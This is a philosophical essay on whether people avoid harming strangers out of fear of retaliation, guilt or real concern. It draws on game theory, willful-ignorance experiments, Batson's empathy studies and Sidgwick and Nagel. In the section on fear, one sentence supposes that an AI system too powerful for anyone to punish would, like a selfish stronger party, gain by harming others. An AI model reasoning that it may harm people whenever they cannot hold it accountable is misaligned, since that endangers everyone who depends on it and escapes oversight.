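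The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an egoist can usually get the benefits of cooperation without changing her character. She only has to act for long enough as if others mattered, since other people often can't see her motives and may not care about them. Actually coming to care about others could leave her worse off, because it might one day commit her to a sacrifice that brings her nothing in return. On this view, the sensible egoist behaves well in most cases but avoids such sacrifices.

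### Where fear runs out

Secrecy is the most obvious exception, though it has to be fairly complete. Suppose your partner in the standard repeated game notices a defection only with probability *m*, and otherwise carries on as before. If you defect once, you gain 2 now and, if she notices, lose 2 in every later round. You then don't gain by cheating as long as *m* is at least (1 − δ)/δ. With a δ of 0.9, an 11% chance of discovery is enough to deter you, which supports Hobbes's point that it is foolish to rely on other people's mistakes. With a δ of 0.6, the chance has to be 67%. In the secret press *m* is zero, so you gain by cheating however patient you are.

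It is harder to say how much people respond to merely feeling watched. In a study published in 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put up pictures of eyes in some weeks and flowers in others by an honesty box for drinks in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. The result became famous, but in 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined many such experiments in two meta-analyses and found no evidence that images of eyes make people more generous. Real witnesses may still have an effect, because they can act on what they see.

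Fear of retaliation also fails to sustain cooperation when no later round remains in which to retaliate. If both players know that a game lasts ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in the tenth, so selfish players defect there. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dal Bó found less cooperation in games with a fixed end than in games with an uncertain end and the same expected length. A constrained maximiser would cooperate even in the last round with someone she recognised as another constrained maximiser, which is the main practical difference between Gauthier's solution and permanent retaliation.

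Fear of retaliation does not protect victims who cannot hit back. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others", so he could assume that most people were dangerous enough to deserve caution. Suppose, though, that two people are unequal, and the weaker person's button takes *h* units from the stronger one instead of 20. If both press, the stronger person gets 10 − *h*, and her condition for cooperating becomes δ ≥ 10/*h*. When *h* is 20, the threshold is 0.5, as before. When *h* is 12, it rises to about 0.83. When *h* is 10 or less, she will press however patient she is, because her victim can take no more from her than she gains by pressing. The same would be true of an AI system too powerful for anyone to punish.

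Parents, police forces and charities can fill some of this gap by retaliating on behalf of people who can't do it themselves. But if everyone is selfish, they will protect the helpless only when it benefits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a drowning person whom you could easily save. The cooperation argument implies that you have no duty to save her if neither she nor anyone watching will ever be able to reward or punish you, whereas on ordinary moral views you still do. Gauthier accepted much of this, since his theory excludes duties that don't assume reciprocity from the other person.

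Even people who can bargain may get little protection. Koons notes that Gauthier's main argument supports being trustworthy rather than fair. If you will honour any deal that leaves you slightly better off than no deal, others can offer you a pittance and keep the rest. Gauthier argued that rational people would therefore refuse unfair terms. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman replied that whoever refuses loses a profitable deal, while everyone benefits from the deterrent effect, so selfish people will leave the refusing to others. Koons's own solution is to refuse to deal with anyone who puts up with unfair partners. If enough people do this, each has a reason to continue, but where few do, someone who starts will mostly lose trading partners.

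### Guiltless and just

In the chapter that contains his reply to the Foole, Hobbes separates the justice of actions from the justice of persons. Someone whose actions are just is "guiltless", but an unrighteous man who holds back out of fear is still unrighteous, because his will is shaped by "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". If you leave the button alone out of fear, the stranger is as safe as she would be with a neighbour who loved her, as long as the penalties last.

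You would also have no other-regarding preference, because the stranger's fate affects your choice only through other people's reactions to it. An observer predicting your choice would need to know about the cameras, the courts and your plans to move abroad, but not how much the button hurts the stranger. Not everyone is like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Batson's high-empathy participants helped no less when they believed their behaviour would stay secret.

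Fear doesn't always protect the victim, either. If a witness is the only person who could report you, the same fear that kept you from harming the stranger may give you a reason to silence the witness. If you belong to a gang that beats members badly enough for refusing to press the button, you will press it even when it pays you nothing.

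## Not harming others to avoid feeling bad

The prospect of feeling bad can stop you from harming a stranger even in secret, when you have no reason to fear other people's reactions. Suppose you could press a button that would make her suffer. You don't press it because you expect that you would feel guilty afterwards or find the thought of her pain upsetting, and you want to avoid those feelings. On this account, you do want the stranger to stay safe, but only as a means to your own peace of mind.

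Let *g* be the total amount you expect to suffer from bad feelings, in the same units as the gain. Pressing is then worth 10 − *g* to you, so you hold back when *g* is at least 10. Guilt usually depends on what you did to the victim, whereas a fixed fine doesn't. If you expect to suffer *k* units for each unit of harm you cause, pressing is worth 10 − 20*k*, and you hold back when *k* is at least one half. If the harm were 200 units, a *k* of one twentieth would be enough. So if your bad feelings grow in proportion to the harm, they give the stranger some protection that fear of punishment doesn't.

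However, people can only feel guilty about harm they believe they cause. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that a harmful button is harmless. An altruist would press it, and so would a person who only fears guilt. But the altruist would want somebody to correct her, while the other person is better off mistaken because the mistake spares her the guilt.

Psychologists distinguish guilt from personal distress, which is one's own upset or alarm at another's suffering. You could feel personal distress while watching somebody else press the button, and leaving the room might end it. You feel guilty only if you think you did something wrong, and the feeling can continue after you leave.

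### Can you feel guilty without caring?

The main objection to this account applies to the button as it did to the soldier who supposedly jumped on the grenade to avoid guilt. If you didn't care whether you hurt strangers, why would it bother you to remember hurting one? People who don't care about chess aren't ashamed of losing at it. So if you expect to feel guilty, you presumably care about something besides your own feelings, and that concern might have stopped you even if you hadn't expected to feel guilty.

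This resembles Butler's argument about pleasure, and an egoist can answer it as she did in the case of Lincoln's piglets, by saying that you can feel bad about harming people without being concerned for them. Perhaps your parents scolded you for hitting other children until the thought of hurting anyone made you anxious, and the button makes you anxious in the same way. Or perhaps the reaction is innate, like a fear of heights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this could work in parents. A mother's belief that her child is in distress causes her pain, and she helps because she believes that helping will stop the pain. She doesn't need an ultimate desire for the child's good.

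I find this reply more convincing for distress than for guilt. A baby's cry might hurt a parent much as a fire alarm does, but guilt includes the judgement that I did wrong, and it is hard to see why that judgement would hurt someone indifferent to wrongdoing. Still, some people who grew up in strict religious homes feel guilty about working on a Sunday long after they stopped thinking it wrong. You could insist that they feel only anxiety, and that real guilt requires concern about doing wrong. But then the egoist can say that anxiety stops people from pressing the button. And even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that people want to do right, not that they care about the stranger.

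If the egoist is right that we avoid harming strangers only because it would make us feel bad, strangers are protected only when we expect to feel bad enough. Sober and Wilson listed several ways this kind of motive could fail in parents. The belief that a child is in distress might cause too little pain, or none, just as some injuries cause none. The parent might also think of a better way to reduce her pain than helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a direct desire for the child's good could also be too weak, so we can't say which motive would produce more care without knowing how strong each is. That seems right about the first two failures. The third is different because a parent who wants her child to be well can't satisfy that desire by changing how she herself feels.

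### Wanting her safe and wanting to feel that she is

Suppose you lean on the button by accident and have two ways to respond. The first undoes the harm but leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that the stranger suffered. The second lets her suffer but convinces you that she was fine. If you want only peace of mind, you should choose the second. If you want her to be safe, you have a reason to choose the first, even though you will feel guilty for years about suffering that didn't happen.

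In ordinary life the two desires rarely lead to different choices, because the easiest way to believe that you haven't hurt anyone is not to hurt anyone. They can lead to different choices in the case of the forgotten press. Let *u* be the unease you feel while deciding, and let *g* now stand only for the guilt that comes later. The secret press is worth 10 − *u* − *g*, and the forgotten press is worth 10 − *u*. If *u* is 2 and *g* is 15, the secret press is worth −7 and the forgotten press is worth 8. A person who only wanted to avoid feeling bad would refuse the secret press but make the forgotten one. She would even give up as much as 8 units for a drug that erased the memory. So if you would refuse to press even when sure you would forget, then either *u* is at least 10 for you, though the unease lasts only a few moments, or something besides your feelings is stopping you.

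The philosopher Robert Nozick used a larger version of this idea against the view that only experiences matter to us. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. Once inside, you would think you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reasons not to plug in. One reason, he thought, is that we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

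The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar refusal in Read the Sequences' *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He also says he wouldn't enter a holodeck, the simulated world of *Star Trek*, even if another pill could make him forget it was a simulation.

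If Yudkowsky cared only about how the rest of his life would feel, he should have wanted Stock's pill. But he wants the discovery as well as the joy. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it, and he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room that nobody ever saw.

Refusing the pill is evidence against hedonism, but it is weaker evidence against egoism and no evidence of altruism. The discoveries would be Yudkowsky's own, and an egoist who thinks real achievement makes a life go better can refuse the pill for her own sake. The forgotten press is a better test of concern for others, because you would be forgetting somebody else's suffering. Both cases also rely on what people say they would do, and FeldmanHall's volunteers showed that this can differ greatly from what they do when the money seems real.

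### The unpleasant thought of the pill

A hedonist can reply that Yudkowsky refuses because the thought of taking the pill is already unpleasant. He knows he would be happy afterwards, but he has to decide beforehand, while the idea of a fake life disgusts him. Similarly, you might not press the forgotten button because having your finger on it makes you feel sick now.

People often put up with brief unpleasantness when they expect to gain from it. If you wanted only to feel good, you would endure a few seconds of disgust at the pill in return for years of pleasure, just as you endure injections you dislike. A hedonist therefore has to say either that the disgust is extraordinarily strong, or that people give far more weight to what they feel now than to what they will feel later. The second claim is not absurd, since people do put off going to the dentist. But it differs from the original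 theory that you hold back because of the guilt you expect to feel.

A feeling that moves you to act is also different from a feeling you are trying to get rid of. Fear may make you run from a bear, but you run to avoid getting eaten, and a sedative would not satisfy you. If disgust at the button works the same way, it could be how your concern for the stranger makes you act, and hedonism would be false even though a feeling came before every choice. A hedonist has to claim that people at the button would be just as content with a sedative. If they were offered one and refused, that wouldn't quite settle the matter, because she could say that the thought of the sedative was unpleasant too. She can say this about any offer, but then she needs some reason besides the refusal to think that people want to escape the unpleasant thought.

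### Looking away

Someone who only wants to avoid guilt can also avoid finding out what her choices do, which is easier than behaving well, while someone who wants to protect other people has a reason to find out. Economists have tested this prediction by making it easy for people to stay ignorant. Batson tested a related one by making it easy for people to walk away from a person in need.

In the best-known experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*) asked people to choose between two options that each paid them and an anonymous partner. The partner's payment also depended on which of two situations the pair was in.

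| Option | Situation 1: interests conflict | Situation 2: interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the partner | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the partner |
| B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the partner | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the partner |

One group knew they were in situation 1, and 74% of them chose B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more. A second group knew only that the two situations were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which one they were in. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A, accepting an even chance that their partner would get only $1. Among those who clicked and found they were in situation 1, only 25% chose A.

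This is odd if the people who chose B in the first group wanted their partners to have the money. Someone who clicks and picks whichever option gives her partner $5 earns $5.50 on average. Someone who takes A without clicking earns $6, but her partner gets only $3 on average. Clicking therefore costs her 50 cents and gives her partner $2, the same rate as giving up $1 to provide $4. Anyone who accepts one of these trades for the partner's sake should accept the other. Spiekermann concludes that the result rules out theories that explain people's choices only by their preferences about how money is distributed.

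Dana and colleagues concluded that many of the people who shared in the first group did so mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Their dislike of appearing unfair to others could be a concern for reputation. But Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding with a double-blind design, which in games like this normally means that the experimenters can't tell who chose what. It is therefore more likely that people shared because they cared how they saw themselves.

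Fear of guilt explains the result only if being able to say "I didn't know" removes more than half of the guilt. Suppose you would pay up to *g* dollars to avoid the guilt of knowingly taking A in situation 1. You choose B in the first group if *g* is at least 1. If taking A without clicking makes you feel half as guilty, because the harm is half as likely, you would pay at least 50 cents to avoid that guilt. Staying ignorant saves you only 50 cents on average, so you gain nothing by it.

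Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. These people sincerely follow a rule that requires less of them when they are uncertain. But the rule is suspiciously convenient when they could end the uncertainty with a free click.

### Who looks away, and why

Later studies show that the effect is real but varies a lot. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. It found that 40% of people avoided easily available information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone knew the consequences. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 studies that used Dana's game, in which between 16% and 73% of people stayed ignorant, with a median of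 44%. Far fewer people stayed ignorant in one experiment when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and some Norwegian samples showed no effect.

Some people who don't click may be confused or in a hurry rather than making an excuse. Vu and her co-author Margarita Leib address this in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. People who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than people who simply received the information. If people stayed ignorant at random, those who looked would be no more generous, so ignorance must appeal more to people who are less willing to share.

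However, seven points is a small difference. When everyone knew the consequences, 55% chose the altruistic option. If the 60% who look would choose it 62% of the time, the 40% who don't look would have to choose it about 45% of the time, if told the consequences, to bring the average to 55%. This rough calculation assumes that choosing to look doesn't itself make people more generous. But it suggests that nearly half of those who stayed ignorant were not simply selfish, since they would have given up money for their partner if they had known.

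tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to separate the reasons for not looking. They point out that A is the only sensible choice for anyone who doesn't click, since it pays the chooser more and is just as likely to be good for the partner. People who are bored or distracted will therefore look selfish too. The researchers recruited 878 people online and had them make three kinds of decision, with and without hidden payoffs:

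- When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% left the charity's payoff hidden.
- When they chose between a fair and an efficient way to divide money between two charities, with none of their own at stake, 20.4% left a payoff hidden.
- When one option was simply better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% still didn't look.

People who have nothing to gain don't need an excuse for selfishness, so something else must explain the second and third results. Some people probably weren't paying attention. Others may have wanted to avoid choosing between two good causes because they found the choice itself unpleasant, not because they would feel guilty about taking money for themselves.

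Because the same people made several decisions, tho Pesch and colleagues could also sort them by how they behaved when their own money was at stake. About 61% were generous whether or not they could stay ignorant, and 19% were selfish in both cases. Another 17% were generous when they could see the consequences and selfish when they could avoid seeing them. Only about a fifth of the decisions to stay ignorant clearly fitted the pattern of people who avoided information only when their own interests might conflict with the charity's, and who would have shared if they had seen the conflict. This may underestimate how often people were avoiding guilt, because some of the consistently selfish people may also have stayed ignorant to feel better about what they were going to do anyway. The proportions are also approximate, since less generous people were more likely to drop out and participants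 chose to see the consequences more often as the study went on.

No single motive explains all of this behaviour. People who cared only about their partners' money would always look, and people who cared only about their own would not have shared. The guilt account best describes the 17% who changed their behaviour. They give something up when they can't avoid knowing whom they would hurt, and stop doing so when they can avoid knowing.

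The consistently generous majority are harder to classify. Many of them looked when they could have stayed comfortably ignorant and kept the money, as you would expect if they cared about the charity. But a person who expects to feel guilty about not checking will also look, and will then share to avoid feeling worse. Ignorance would spare her the guilt only if she didn't know she had chosen it.

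## Experiments that try to separate altruistic from egoistic helping

Someone who gives money to a charity when she could have declined may care about the charity, or she may want to avoid feeling guilty. To find out which, an experimenter has to give people a way to get the personal benefit, such as avoiding guilt, without helping. If they help anyway, they probably had another motive. Daniel Batson and his colleagues spent about four decades designing such experiments.

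Batson studied people who could help someone in trouble, so his experiments did not test whether people would refuse to gain by harming someone, as they could by pressing the button. But if even one person helps a stranger for the stranger's sake, egoism is false, and the same desire could give that person a reason not to press the button.

### The empathy-altruism hypothesis

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, proposed that when we feel empathy for someone in need, we become motivated to benefit that person as an ultimate goal. By "empathy" Batson meant empathic concern (feeling for someone, as in sympathy or compassion), not personal distress. Under his hypothesis, people may still often help for other reasons, and someone who feels empathic concern may not help if she wants something else more.

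Psychologists produce empathic concern mainly by asking people to imagine how the person in need feels or by making that person seem similar to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a range of studies in which people who felt more empathic concern were more likely to help.

Egoists can accept that finding and explain it by self-interest. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, sorts their explanations into three groups. People who feel empathic concern might help because the feeling is unpleasant and they want it to stop. They might fear that others will blame them, or that they will blame themselves, if they don't help. Or they might expect a reward, such as praise or a better mood.

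Batson tested each of these explanations separately. He looked for a situation in which people could get the supposed benefit without helping, then compared people who felt a lot of empathic concern with people who felt little. If the egoistic explanation was right, the first group should stop helping once they had an easier way to get that benefit.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

The best-known of these experiments, published in 1981, tested whether people help in order to end their own discomfort. In it, 44 female students each watched another student, Elaine, try to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students believed they were watching her on closed-circuit television, but the video was a recording and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She clearly found the shocks very uncomfortable, and after her second trial she explained that a childhood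 trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. An assistant suggested that the student watching might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the student whether she was willing.

Before watching, each student read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half the students saw answers very similar to their own from some weeks earlier, which was meant to make them feel more empathic concern. The others saw very different answers. The researchers told half of each group that if they refused to swap places, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the rest that they could leave. The table gives the percentage who agreed to take the shocks.

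| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

The students who thought Elaine was different from them behaved as the egoist would expect. Most of them took the shocks if they would otherwise have to watch, and most of them left if they could. Almost all of the other students took Elaine's place even when they could leave. If they had wanted only to stop feeling bad, they should have left too, since walking out is much easier than taking electric shocks.

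Each group contained only 11 students, so the percentages represent 2, 7, 10 and 9 people. In the first row, being free to leave made a difference of only five students. One experiment of this size would be weak evidence, but Batson's group ran six of this kind, with two different people in need and two ways of making it easy to leave. They found the same pattern in all but one, in which they had deliberately made helping more painful.

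Similarity may also do more than produce empathic concern. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* suggests that people help because they see the person in need as a member of their own group. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued that people help when they feel a kind of oneness with the person in need.

### Leaving the room without forgetting

A more serious objection is that leaving the room may not end the discomfort. If your mother were in great distress and you walked out, you would probably keep thinking about her. Perhaps the students who felt for Elaine expected to keep thinking about her too, while the others expected to forget her soon. If so, only the second group had an easy way to stop feeling bad, and self-interest alone could explain every result in the table.

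In two experiments published in 2009, Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested whether people who feel empathic concern help only to avoid a painful memory. They varied how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need, instead of how easy it was to leave. Someone who helps only to avoid a painful memory has no reason to help if she expects the memory to fade. But people who felt more empathic concern helped more even when they thought it would be comparatively easy to stop thinking about the person.

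A hedonist could still say that these participants helped to relieve what they felt while deciding, but she has to explain why they chose a burdensome way to end a feeling they expected to fade soon anyway. They may also have doubted that they would stop thinking about the person in need, since an experimenter can't control what people believe as precisely as someone constructing a thought experiment can.

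### Janet and the sealed envelopes

People who feel for someone might also help because they fear what others will think if they refuse. To test this, Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) gave students two notes from Janet Arnold, a very lonely first-year student who was far from home and hoped to find a friend. They asked some students to imagine how Janet felt, and the others to be as objective as possible and concentrate on how she got her message across. Each student then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships, which would involve meeting Janet, and could say how much time they were willing to spend with her over the next month.

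Half the students could refuse privately. They believed that nobody else would read Janet's notes, and they returned their answers in sealed envelopes. If they refused, Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. The other students knew that the experimenter would read the notes and that Janet would find out if they refused.

The students who imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, whether their answers were public or private. If they had helped only to avoid disapproval, they should have offered more only when their answers were public. This suggests that fear of what others will think isn't the only reason people help someone they feel for.

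A larger experiment has since made this result less secure. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the study with 280 undergraduates, using an analysis plan they had committed to in advance. Neither the instructions nor the privacy significantly affected how much participants helped. The best estimate was that imagining the other person's feelings made almost no difference, but the data are compatible with anything from about 30% fewer hours of help to about 70% more.

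People who reported more empathic concern did offer more time. But the researchers hadn't caused the difference in concern, and people who are kind or lonely may both feel more for someone like Janet and have more reason to meet her. The researchers seem to have found the results hard to judge. In an earlier draft, McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe (2022) wrote that the results "sit uneasily" with the original evidence, while in the published paper they call them a partially successful replication. The second description seems a little generous, since the effect of the instructions made the 1986 study an experiment on empathy, and that effect did not reappear.

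The new study found signs that people help for different reasons. Participants who agreed that one should care for people in need seemed to be moved by real concern. Those who thought it important to show others that they were moral seemed to help partly to avoid disapproval.

Other large studies support the link between empathic concern and helping but provide less evidence about motives. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a preregistered online study with 680 people and described their findings as "unambiguously supportive" of the link. This is reassuring because many of Batson's experiments were small. But egoists can accept the link, since they offer explanations of it.

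McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering*, combined many experiments that used instructions like those in the Janet study. People told to stay objective felt less empathic concern than people given no instructions, but people told to imagine the other person's feelings did not feel significantly more. So the "high-empathy" students in such experiments may just be reacting normally, while the others are holding back. If so, the empathic concern Batson studied is fairly common outside the laboratory, though experimenters can't easily increase it.

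### Having a good excuse

The students who felt for Janet may also have expected to feel guilty if they refused, whether or not anyone found out.

In studies published in 1988, Batson and colleagues tested whether people help only to avoid guilt. They gave some people a good excuse for not helping, such as being told that most people asked before them had refused. If guilt were the only motive, an excuse should reduce helping by making refusal feel more acceptable. It did so among people who felt little empathic concern, but those who felt a lot kept helping at a high rate.

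The first group resembles the volunteers who shared less when they could avoid knowing how their choices affected an anonymous partner. Nothing in that game encouraged them to feel for the partner, so both sets of results could be right. Guilt may explain much of what people do for strangers they feel nothing for, while people who feel for someone may have another reason to help.

The egoist can answer, as she did about leaving the room, that perhaps an excuse removes guilt only for people who didn't feel much to begin with. This is possible, but she now has to claim that when people feel for someone, neither walking away nor having an excuse makes them feel any better about refusing to help.

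### Relief from sadness, and joy at good news

Cialdini and colleagues proposed that seeing someone suffer makes people sad, and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. Their first experiments, published in 1987, seemed to support this. If the proposal is right, people should help less when they expect their mood to improve whether or not they help. But in later experiments, people who felt a lot of empathic concern volunteered just as often when they expected this.

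A 1990 study by John Dovidio and colleagues also counts against this explanation. The researchers told participants about a young woman with two problems and led them to feel sympathy for her about one. Those participants became more willing to help with that problem but not with the other. If they had only wanted the good mood that comes from doing a kind act, helping with either problem should have given them that.

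Sober and Wilson replied that we are usually sad about something in particular, and that an unrelated pleasure doesn't cure that kind of sadness. Perhaps people who feel sad about Elaine help because they believe nothing else will make them feel better. Batson thought the experiments on leaving the room had already ruled this out. May disagrees, because someone who expects her sadness to last has no reason to leave.

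But May argues that Sober and Wilson's explanation isn't really egoistic, because the desire it describes can't be satisfied unless someone else benefits. Suppose Liz wants, for its own sake, to play a game of tennis that she and her friend Tracy both enjoy. If Tracy is miserable, Liz doesn't get what she wanted, even if she enjoys herself. Her desire is partly for Tracy's benefit, so an egoist can't allow it as an ultimate desire. In the same way, if a participant ultimately wants to feel better *through Elaine's being safe*, she wants something for Elaine as well as for herself.

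Sober and Wilson could reply that she wants only to stop feeling sad, which would be an egoistic desire, and believes that she will stop only if Elaine is safe. But if she expects to stop thinking about Elaine soon, she should expect the sadness to go too. The people in Stocks's experiments still helped when they thought they could easily stop thinking about the person in need. This version of the explanation therefore has trouble with Stocks's results, even if it can explain the results of the experiments on leaving the room.

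People might also help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. In 1991 Batson and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that they would hear how the person was doing afterwards and others that they would not. People who felt a lot of empathic concern helped at least as readily when they expected no news. In related experiments, participants learned how likely the person in need was to have improved, then chose whether to hear an update about her. If they were after shared joy, those with more empathic concern should have become keener to hear the update as the odds of good news rose, but they did not. Sober and Wilson still think this explanation could be right. For example, a person who is confident that her help will work may enjoy imagining the result without hearing about it, although that would be a fairly small reward for taking on someone else's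 troubles.

### When helping hurts more

Batson's group published an exception to the Elaine pattern in 1983. Participants learned that the shocks they would receive were the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who reported a good deal of empathic concern tended to help when they had to keep watching and to leave when they could.

This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people can want something for its own sake and still give it up when it requires a larger sacrifice, as they do with holidays when prices rise. But it does show that an ultimate desire for another person's welfare may be too weak to change what someone does. A person with a real concern for the stranger might still press the button if the reward were large enough.

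The desire may also be absent when the person in need is easy to ignore. Nine of the 11 students who thought Elaine was different from them and were free to leave did so. Batson accepts that people are less likely to feel empathic concern about needs that are abstract or that affect nobody in particular, and that such concern can lead them to favour whoever they feel for at others' expense. The stranger in the button case has no name or face, and nobody has asked you to imagine how she feels. Even if Batson is right about Elaine, his experiments give little reason to think that empathic concern would protect that stranger.

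*Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that people who took an anonymous partner's perspective were no more generous when they divided real money with that partner. This may not be a fair test of Batson's hypothesis, which is about people in need, because a partner in a game who wants money isn't necessarily in need.

Some people make large sacrifices for strangers, and empathic concern may not be their only reason. Law (2026) compared effective altruists, who use evidence to choose donations that will do strangers the most good, with "extraordinary altruists", such as people who donate a kidney to a stranger. Empathy and reasoning together often predicted the greatest willingness to count everyone's welfare equally and do as much good as possible. The study suggests that reasoning can extend people's concern to strangers who would not otherwise move them, but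 it doesn't show whether either group ultimately wants others to do well.

### Toddlers who help

The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room, without being asked or rewarded, to pick up a clothes peg that an experimenter had dropped. They did it even if they had to stop playing with a new toy or climb over obstacles, and even when their parents weren't there. In another experiment, 20-month-olds who had received rewards for helping became less likely to help afterwards, which would be strange if they had helped only for rewards.

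Warneken and Tomasello did not try to rule out egoistic motives as thoroughly as Batson did. The children may have learned at home that adults smile at those who pick things up, and may have wanted the experimenter's approval. Their age counts against this explanation to some extent, because children seem to start managing their reputations in sophisticated ways only later, but wanting a smile doesn't require much sophistication. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson praised Warneken's work but told him that it did not address the full range of egoistic alternatives. He also thought that much of this helping probably did not come from empathic concern. If so, the helping might not be altruistic, or children might have a source of altruism that his hypothesis doesn't cover.

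A later experiment separated wanting to help from wanting the other person to get help. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello had two-year-olds watch an adult who needed something and measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal. The pupils shrank about as much when somebody else helped the adult as when the child did, and stayed wider when nobody helped. So the children apparently weren't after credit for helping. They may still have wanted the adult's trouble to end because watching it bothered them, the explanation Batson tested by letting people leave.

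### What remains after elimination

Batson thought that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for all the results, so he provisionally accepted that empathic concern produces altruism. He compared his reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true, however improbable.

This conclusion is too strong, because Batson did not eliminate every alternative. Even if every egoistic explanation failed, people might be helping because they want to follow a moral principle, which isn't altruism. Cialdini also objected to testing egoistic explanations one at a time. People might help Elaine to avoid guilt and Janet to avoid disapproval, so showing that neither motive explains both decisions would not rule out egoism. Batson answered that the experiments were similar enough to expect a single explanation.

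That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't proof. The evidence is more persuasive as a comparison of the two explanations than as an attempt to rule out every egoistic one. Each experiment could have turned out the way an egoist predicted, and most of them didn't. An egoist can explain the results afterwards, but she has to assume that people who feel empathic concern expect to keep feeling bad if they leave or have an excuse not to help, that they don't expect to feel much better if something else cheers them up, and that people who feel less concern have different expectations. The altruist explains the same results by assuming that people who feel for someone want that person to be all right. That makes altruism the more likely explanation of this kind of helping, though the small samples and the disappointing Janet replication are good reasons not to be very confident.

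The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one egoistic explanation that nobody has tested systematically. If the students believed that God would punish them for refusing to help, and was especially likely to do so when they felt for the person in need, then they had a selfish reason to take Elaine's place when they could have left. They had the same reason to help Janet in private, because God would know what they chose despite the sealed envelopes. It isn't obvious why people would believe that God cares more about the needs they happen to find moving. But researchers could test the explanation by comparing believers with non-believers. If fear of God motivates people to help in these experiments, atheists who feel for Elaine should leave when they can.

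## Whether caring about one's own future commits one to caring about others

A selfish person who doesn't press the button out of fear or guilt is avoiding consequences for herself. Other arguments are meant to show that the stranger's pain is already her concern, perhaps because she could turn out to be the stranger, or because the distinction between them matters less than she thinks. If one of these arguments works, egoists are mistaken by their own standards, whatever Batson's experiments show about human motives.

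### Sidgwick's question

Suppose pressing a button gives you 10 units of pleasure today but causes you 20 units of pain in thirty years. Almost everyone would call pressing it foolish. If a stranger would suffer the pain instead, a rational egoist thinks pressing it makes sense. Yet in both cases, you feel none of the pain when you press the button. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked egoists to explain the difference. Egoists ask why anyone should give up her own happiness for somebody else's. Sidgwick answered that we can also ask why she should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later, or why she should care more about her own future feelings than about other people's.

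Sidgwick didn't think the question refuted egoism. Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, quotes his claim that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Sidgwick thought this distinction gave each of us a special concern for our own existence. He also thought that a rational person cares equally about every part of her own life. He concluded that being moral and being selfish are both rational, and he could not say which should take priority when they conflict.

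An egoist gives equal weight to every time in her own life but not to every person, so she can be challenged from two sides. Someone who cares only about the present can ask why she saves for a pension, and someone who cares about everybody can ask why she cares only about herself. She will probably answer both that the pain she feels in thirty years will be her own, whereas a stranger's pain will not.

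### Nagel on being one person among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel began with prudence. If you will need to speak Italian in Rome next month, you have a reason to take lessons now, even if you have no present desire to speak it. Nagel thought this was because you see the present as one time among others that are equally real. In his view, if you agreed that you would have a reason to speak Italian next month but saw no reason in that to act today, you would be treating your future as unreal.

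He then made the same argument about people. You are one person among others who are equally real, so you should be able to judge your own situation from the outside. If your pain still seems to give a reason for action from there, the reason must be that *someone* is in pain, and a stranger's pain gives the same reason. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You not only wish he would move but think he has a reason to, and you resent it if he doesn't. If your pain can give him a reason to act, then you can also have a reason to act when he is the one in pain.

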